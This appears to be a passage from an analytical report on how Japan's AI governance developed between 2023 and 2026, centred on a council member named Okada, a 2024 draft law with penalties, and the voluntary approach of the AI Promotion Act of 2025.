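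AI was likely to be even harder to audit. The speaker questioned how far an auditor could deal with fairness and bias, and noted that an audit of a system that keeps learning describes only how it behaved at the time. The speaker also said that certification must not mislead people into thinking someone had approved an AI model in general, and that very strict and formal checklists might only add to the cost of superficial compliance. The speaker asked officials to work out what audits could and could not establish before designing a system around them.

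The speaker was probably Okada. Members spoke in list order that day, except for Ema, who spoke near the end, and the other speakers' subjects fit the other members. The argument also addresses a problem he had not resolved in May, when he wanted companies to govern themselves but conceded that someone had to make self-governance effective. In November he still proposed no mechanism, though he was clearer about what might go wrong with the obvious ones.

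The next speaker, probably Kawahara, gave another reason to distrust seals of approval. People were connecting AI services to other tools and passing the results on to customers, becoming providers without realising it. Even if each service was sound, the combination might not be. The speaker on disinformation, who may again have been Yamaguchi, hoped the study would show how transparent foreign companies' headquarters would allow them to be, and said the answer might lead to talk of legislation. In May Yamaguchi had warned the council against starting with strong legal regulation.

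### Okada's part in the drafting

Okada commented on the guidelines at the council and also worked on them at the economy ministry. He is on the member list of a working group that the ministry set up under its expert panel on the guidelines. Eight of the group's eleven members are listed as lawyers. The ministry and Boston Consulting Group acted as the secretariat.

Members of the panel and the working group commented on drafts over about six months. In its opening remarks at the panel's meeting on 15 December 2023, the ministry thanked them for answering many requests for comments since the end of June. 総務省's *AIネットワーク社会推進会議（第27回）・AIガバナンス検討会（第23回）・AI事業者ガイドライン検討会（第3回） 合同会議 議事概要* (2024), the record of a joint meeting on 14 March 2024, lists a "member Okada" among the working group members present. In 総務省・経済産業省's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.0版） 概要* (2024), the two ministries also credit the working groups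 with helping to bring in views from industry, universities and civil society.

It is fair to say that Okada helped shape the guidelines, but there is no evidence that he wrote any particular passage. The secretariat may have done most of the writing, and his comments are not public. His membership strengthens the case for attributing the September remark to him, since it expressed sympathy for the drafters. When the council approved version 1.0 in April 2024, after a month of public consultation, he was therefore approving a text he had already worked on. Ema, a member of the economy ministry's panel, was in a similar position.

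Outside the council, Okada put his name to a February 2024 draft on AI law from volunteers in a ruling-party working group. The draft treated how to make guidelines effective as a policy choice for each country.

### Where they stand in 2026

The guidelines are still in use and still voluntary. Kitahama Partners' *Newsletter (AI, Blockchain, IoT)* (2026) reported that the two ministries published version 1.2 on 31 March 2026, and the law firm One Asia Lawyers still described it as the latest version in August. The AI Promotion Act of 2025 did not replace such guidelines. According to 総務省, Japan's domestic guidelines still give concrete direction suited to each field, in line with the Act. The AI Guidelines for Business are still so long that readers need help with them. Minoda (2026) reports that the government has been working on a draft guide to using them and on aids such as a chatbot,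 similar to the help the first speaker requested in December 2023.

Okada is not on the economy ministry panel's member list for March 2026. This is weak evidence that he is no longer involved, because he was not on the panel in December 2023 either, only in the working group beneath it.

The Hiroshima process has grown well beyond the G7. Its Friends Group of supporting governments had 66 members and 38 partner organisations in March 2026, according to the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026).

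Far fewer organisations report on what they do under the code. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that does much of the G7's technical work on AI, opened a voluntary reporting system in February 2025, and CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* counts 25 organisations with published reports by 4 May 2026. Later that month the OECD (2026) launched a simpler version meant to attract smaller companies. The OECD's next review will include reports submitted by 1 September, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

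These organisations describe their own practices. This makes their governance more visible, as the November speaker wanted, but readers still need another way to check that the reports are accurate.

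## From guidelines to a statute, 2024 to 2026

Okada wanted Japan to go beyond guidelines and voluntary reports. The February 2024 draft that he signed with four other volunteers from a working group of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) outlined a binding AI law. Two of the other signatories, the lawyer Keiji Tonomura and the law professor Naoto Ikegai, later joined the government's study group on AI law.

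### A draft with penalties

The draft was aimed at developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products. The government would designate developers according to the size and purpose of their models. Each would then have seven duties, which the drafters adapted from promises that large AI companies had made to the US government:

- test models for safety in especially risky areas, using both staff and outsiders
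- share information about risks with the government and other companies
- protect unpublished model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
- have outsiders look for vulnerabilities and report them
- let users know when they are dealing with generative AI
- publish what a model can and cannot do
- support research on the risks to society

The statute would state these duties in general terms, and companies or industry bodies would write the detailed standards. Developers would report regularly to the government or to a body such as the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which Japan set up that month to work on safety testing. If a developer broke the rules or an incident occurred, officials could demand information and inspect the developer's premises. The drafters proposed fines and criminal penalties but left the amounts open.

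They gave two scenarios to show why Japan needed this. In one, a company from a country outside the Hiroshima process offers a powerful model in Japan, and the Japanese government knows nothing about its training data or security. In the other, an American company shares information voluntarily until something goes wrong. It then deals first with American and European regulators, who have legal powers over it, and Japan gets less information later than it otherwise would.

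Five people signed the draft, so Okada may not have agreed with every detail, but it is still good evidence of the kind of law he could accept. It is much more definite than his May 2023 paper, in which he only asked how the state would enforce a law. The drafters also used the digital platform transparency law as a model, as Okada had very probably done at the council.

### Officials consider hard law

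The Liberal Democratic Party's AI project team was more cautious. In the party's *AIホワイトペーパー 2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略*, published in April 2024, the team proposed relying mainly on voluntary action, with soft law and the minimum necessary hard law.

The AI Strategy Team brought its own paper to the council's ninth meeting, on 22 May 2024. Officials had begun the research in November 2023, after critics argued that self-regulation might not reduce the risks enough and that fair competition might need proper rules. In the paper, which the Cabinet Office published, the team recommended using soft law as far as possible while examining what binding rules high-risk AI needed. The team sorted the options by who was involved and how much harm was possible.

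| | Large impact or high risk | Small impact and low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Consider whether a law should require internal safeguards and disclosure | Guidelines; avoid regulation |
| Providers and users | Existing laws for each industry, such as those on medical devices and vehicles, with changes where needed | Guidelines; published governance policies; possibly private certification |

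Officials were most open to a new statute for high-risk developers. They suggested that a law could set out the basics and AISI could work out the details with companies. They did not want to define high risk by a model's size alone, because size might stop being a good guide to ability. They also thought a law would have to cover foreign companies.

Officials proposed that the government investigate AI likely to be misused, publish the results and warn the public. They noted that some people wanted the government to be able to order improvements or name the companies responsible.

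Most of Okada's seven questions come up in the paper, but this is weak evidence of his influence, because by 2024 anyone comparing European and American AI rules would have come across them.

### What counts as high risk?

Six members besides Matsuo commented on 22 May, in two rounds and apparently in the same order each time. Okada was probably the third of them. According to the Cabinet Office of Japan, the other five talked in the first round about creators, a survey of generative AI use, chip design, computing capacity and international negotiations. These subjects fit Sadoshima, Yamaguchi, Kawahara, Tanaka and Ema, which leaves only Okada.

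The third speaker thought that the foundations were in place and that the government should now look for specific problems in each industry. Some obstacles to using AI might turn out to be obstacles to using digital technology in general. The speaker also warned of regulatory capture, in which a regulator ends up serving the companies it is supposed to regulate.

The Strategy Team had also feared that regulators would not understand such opaque technology, and it concluded that enforcement would need the expertise of private companies. The speaker was happy to use that expertise but wanted the government to recruit more specialists of its own to AISI and other public bodies. This seems the better answer, since a regulator that relies on industry for all its experts is easier for industry to capture.

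In the second round, the speaker supported the paper's approach to regulation but expected some criticism of it, much of it because people were arguing in vague terms and about different things. The speaker thought they needed to settle what "high risk" meant and which kind of regulation suited it, but did not define the term. In his own paper a year earlier, Okada had asked what counted as high risk, which strengthens the attribution to him.

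### The study group

The council created the AI law study group (AI制度研究会) in July without discussion. The group first met on 2 August, jointly with the council. Jiji Press reported that Kishida gave it four principles: balance innovation against risk, keep the system flexible, follow international guidelines, and have the government buy and use AI properly. He left open whether Japan needed a law.

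The members stayed on after the main meeting, and Okada probably made the first remark in that session. The speaker wanted to keep the strengths of soft law and avoid holding back innovation. But because unforeseen risks might appear, the speaker asked whether Japan needed a flexible legal basis for acting in an emergency and monitoring foreign companies. The speaker thought a "small start" would be enough, as long as it did not come too late.

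The attribution depends on opinions that council members had sent in advance and Matsuo read out earlier in the meeting. One of them is a short version of this remark, including the "small start", so the speaker very likely belonged to the council, where Okada was the only lawyer. Tonomura and Ikegai are therefore unlikely to have been the speaker, although either might have said something similar, since both had signed the February draft with Okada. The remark is milder than the draft and does not mention penalties. The Cabinet Office of Japan records both the remark and Matsuo's summary.

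The members' papers that the Cabinet Office of Japan published for that day include slides labelled "Okada", which are Ryutaro Okada's. None of the papers is by Atsushi Okada.

He also attended the study group's hearings on 10 and 12 September, although he was not a member. At the second, Matsuo was the only other council member present. There is no good reason to attribute any of the members' comments to him.

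The hearings did test the reasoning behind his February draft. On 10 September, a representative of the Japanese AI company Preferred Networks argued against regulating the largest models. The representative said that such rules exist mainly for national security, and that foreign companies would not realistically give Japan security information even if the law required it. Most companies that day preferred existing law and guidelines, according to a comment in the minutes from the Cabinet Office.

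Microsoft's Japanese subsidiary took a different view two days later. Its representative told the group that developers of very high-risk models should have to notify the government. The representative also said that companies running the computing infrastructure should need a licence, because they can see when a customer uses enough computing power to train such a model. Licensing would make it harder for a developer to train one in secret, but a Japanese licence would be of little use if the data centre was outside Japan. That day, the Cabinet Office also recorded a member's comment that soft law alone lacked force.

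### The interim report and the bill

Matsuo presented a draft interim report on 26 December 2024. It left medical devices, self-driving cars and other important systems to existing laws. For AI in general, the government would write guidelines based on the Hiroshima principles, investigate malicious cases and find out what the main AI companies were doing about risk. It would also create a stronger central body for AI policy. Matsuo's outline did not provide for designated developers or penalties.

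The Cabinet Office's *AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024) contains comments on the draft from five members, probably none of them Okada's. The subjects they raised match members of the study group in the order they are listed. That order suggests that the fifth speaker, who praised a "Japanese model" of AI law and said that passing a good law was only the start, was the lawyer Shinnosuke Fukuoka, though the comment could easily be Okada's.

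At the end, Matsuo said he had been struck by the point, made at a study group meeting earlier that day, that the proposed system went beyond a simple choice between hard and soft law. Okada had been making this argument since May 2023, but Matsuo did not say who had made it at the study group.

Shigeru Ishiba, who had succeeded Kishida as prime minister, told ministers to submit a bill soon. A public consultation from 27 December to 23 January drew 4,557 comments. About 2,000 individuals sent more than 4,000 of them, and roughly three quarters of these were about subjects such as disinformation and regulation. Another 340 came from 38 organisations, many of which asked the government not to overdo investigations or certification.

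The council and study group approved the report on 4 February 2025. Officials had added examples of duties to label AI content and more material on retraining workers, but told members that the substance had not changed. The minutes from the Cabinet Office of Japan do not provide enough evidence to attribute any remark to Okada.

The consultation probably came too late to change much. A Cabinet Office outline from December, reposted on a lawyer's website, already included the bill's main principles, basic plan and new headquarters, though staff had yet to settle some of the names. In a January document, Cabinet Office officials explained the bill article by article to the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, the government's legal office.

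### What the Act does

The Diet passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025. Most of it took effect on 4 June and the rest on 1 September. Its aims are to improve people's lives and develop the economy, and the government argued that it needed a new law to promote innovation while dealing with risk. A summary by the Cabinet Office of Japan sets out what the Act provides:

- an AI Strategy Headquarters, led by the prime minister and including every minister
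- a basic plan for AI policy
- support for research, shared facilities, training and education
- government guidelines on the proper development and use of AI, in line with international norms
- powers to gather information, analyse cases in which AI has harmed people's rights or interests, and give companies guidance and advice

The Act also sets out responsibilities for national and local government, research institutions, businesses and the public. Businesses must cooperate with government measures but face no penalty if they do not. A review clause allows for changes if necessary.

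### Okada's seven questions

Okada's questions of May 2023 are a useful test of the Act. The answers here are an analysis and not his own verdict.

1. **Existing law or a special law?** Japan chose both. The Criminal Code and the laws for each industry still deal with harmful conduct, and the new Act adds a headquarters, a plan and powers to investigate. This is close to Okada's view that the government should turn to something new only where existing law falls short.
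2. **What is high risk?** The Act does not answer this. It has no category of high-risk AI with stricter duties, although officials had examined one in May 2024.
3. **Who has to comply?** The Act separates research institutions from businesses, but it does not give developers, providers and business users different duties. For that distinction, companies still have to consult the AI Guidelines for Business.
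4. **Rules or principles?** The Act relies almost entirely on principles and leaves the details to guidelines. It can therefore adapt quickly, but a company learns little from the Act itself about what it has to do.
5. **How can the law get companies to govern themselves?** Officials can publish guidelines, give advice and investigate. These may help a company that wants to behave well. A company that does not has less reason to change, since the Act offers neither a penalty nor a certificate that might impress customers.
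6. **Does it fit international rules?** This is the Act's clearest answer, because its guidelines have to follow international norms. In June 2025 a junior internal affairs minister also suggested using companies' reports under the Hiroshima code when gathering information, so that they would not have to do the same work twice.
7. **How will the state enforce it, including abroad?** The government can investigate and advise, but the Act gives it no way to punish a company that refuses to cooperate. This is a particular problem with a foreign company that has few staff or assets in Japan.

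The Act is therefore much weaker than the law Okada helped draft in February 2024, but it is something like the "small start" he probably asked for that August.

### Is the Act too weak?

The main criticism, the lack of penalties, came up well before the bill did. In August 2024 a member described explaining the business guidelines to foreign companies, which lost interest once they heard there was no penalty. The member said major companies did follow soft law and wanted binding rules kept to a minimum, but thought Japan also needed some way to compel disclosure. In December a speaker on consumer protection, very probably Yuka Kakinuma of a consumer advisers' association, asked for strict legislation against AI-assisted fraud.

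The government answered that existing laws already applied to AI and that excessive regulation would hold back innovation. Ishiba told the council on 2 June 2025 that if AI harmed people's rights or interests, the state would need to investigate under the new Act and, if necessary, guide the companies involved. The government's answer is fair for fraud, which is a crime whether or not the fraudster uses AI, but less convincing for a developer that will not say how it tested its model, because that developer may not be breaking any other law.

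The first member to speak that day, who was probably Okada, offered another defence. The speaker is not named, but only four members attended besides Matsuo, and the next three speakers' subjects (research, manga and disinformation) fit Kawahara, Sadoshima and Yamaguchi, in the order they appear on the attendance list. The first speaker's subject also fits Okada.

The speaker praised Japan for staying on a steady course while Europe was having second thoughts about overregulation and American policy was in confusion. The speaker acknowledged that opinions would differ about the lack of penalties, but said the government should treat it as a strength. Authorities with strong penalties sometimes become reluctant to act when a new technology raises questions with no clear answer, the speaker said. Without penalties, officials and companies could raise problems early and look into them openly.

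The speaker wanted the new headquarters to take on problems that no single ministry could easily handle, including legal grey areas, matters covered by several laws, and disputes that Japan had usually left to private lawsuits. The speaker also wanted officials to learn from foreign regulators' actions and lawsuits against companies such as OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta, whether as examples to follow or to avoid.

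The argument has some merit, since Japan's privacy regulator has rarely used its power to issue emergency orders, but it works best for companies that are willing to talk. In February 2024 Okada had signed a draft that took nearly the opposite view, that foreign companies would give Japan lower priority than countries whose regulators had legal powers. He may have changed his mind after the hearings, though he may also have been making the best of a law that had passed five days earlier, and the prime minister was in the room when he spoke.

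The speaker's last point, about data, was that the debate over the privacy law showed how much effort it took to amend a statute. By the time an amendment took effect, the discussion behind it could be years out of date, and the speaker wanted a quicker way to respond. The Diet took another thirteen months to pass the privacy amendment. The Cabinet Office of Japan published the full speech without naming the speaker.

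### The Expert Panel on AI Strategy

At the same meeting, Ishiba announced that a new group of experts would support the headquarters, and asked the council's members to keep helping. The new group became the Expert Panel on AI Strategy (人工知能戦略専門調査会). Its minutes list Okada as present on 19 September, 4 November and 5 December 2025, and on 9 April 2026.

Ishiba wanted the basic plan and the guidelines for those who develop and use AI by the winter of 2025. The plan was to explain how AI would change daily life, especially outside the big cities, and how Japan could compete in "physical AI", the use of AI in robots and other machines. The guidelines bear more directly on Okada's questions because the Act leaves much of the detail to them.

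By July 2026 the government was emphasizing AI adoption. In slides from that month, the Cabinet Office prioritized physical AI and "vertical AI", meaning systems made for a particular industry, and encouraged ministries to review their own AI work. Officials presented AI mainly as an answer to Japan's shrinking workforce, flat wages and low investment.
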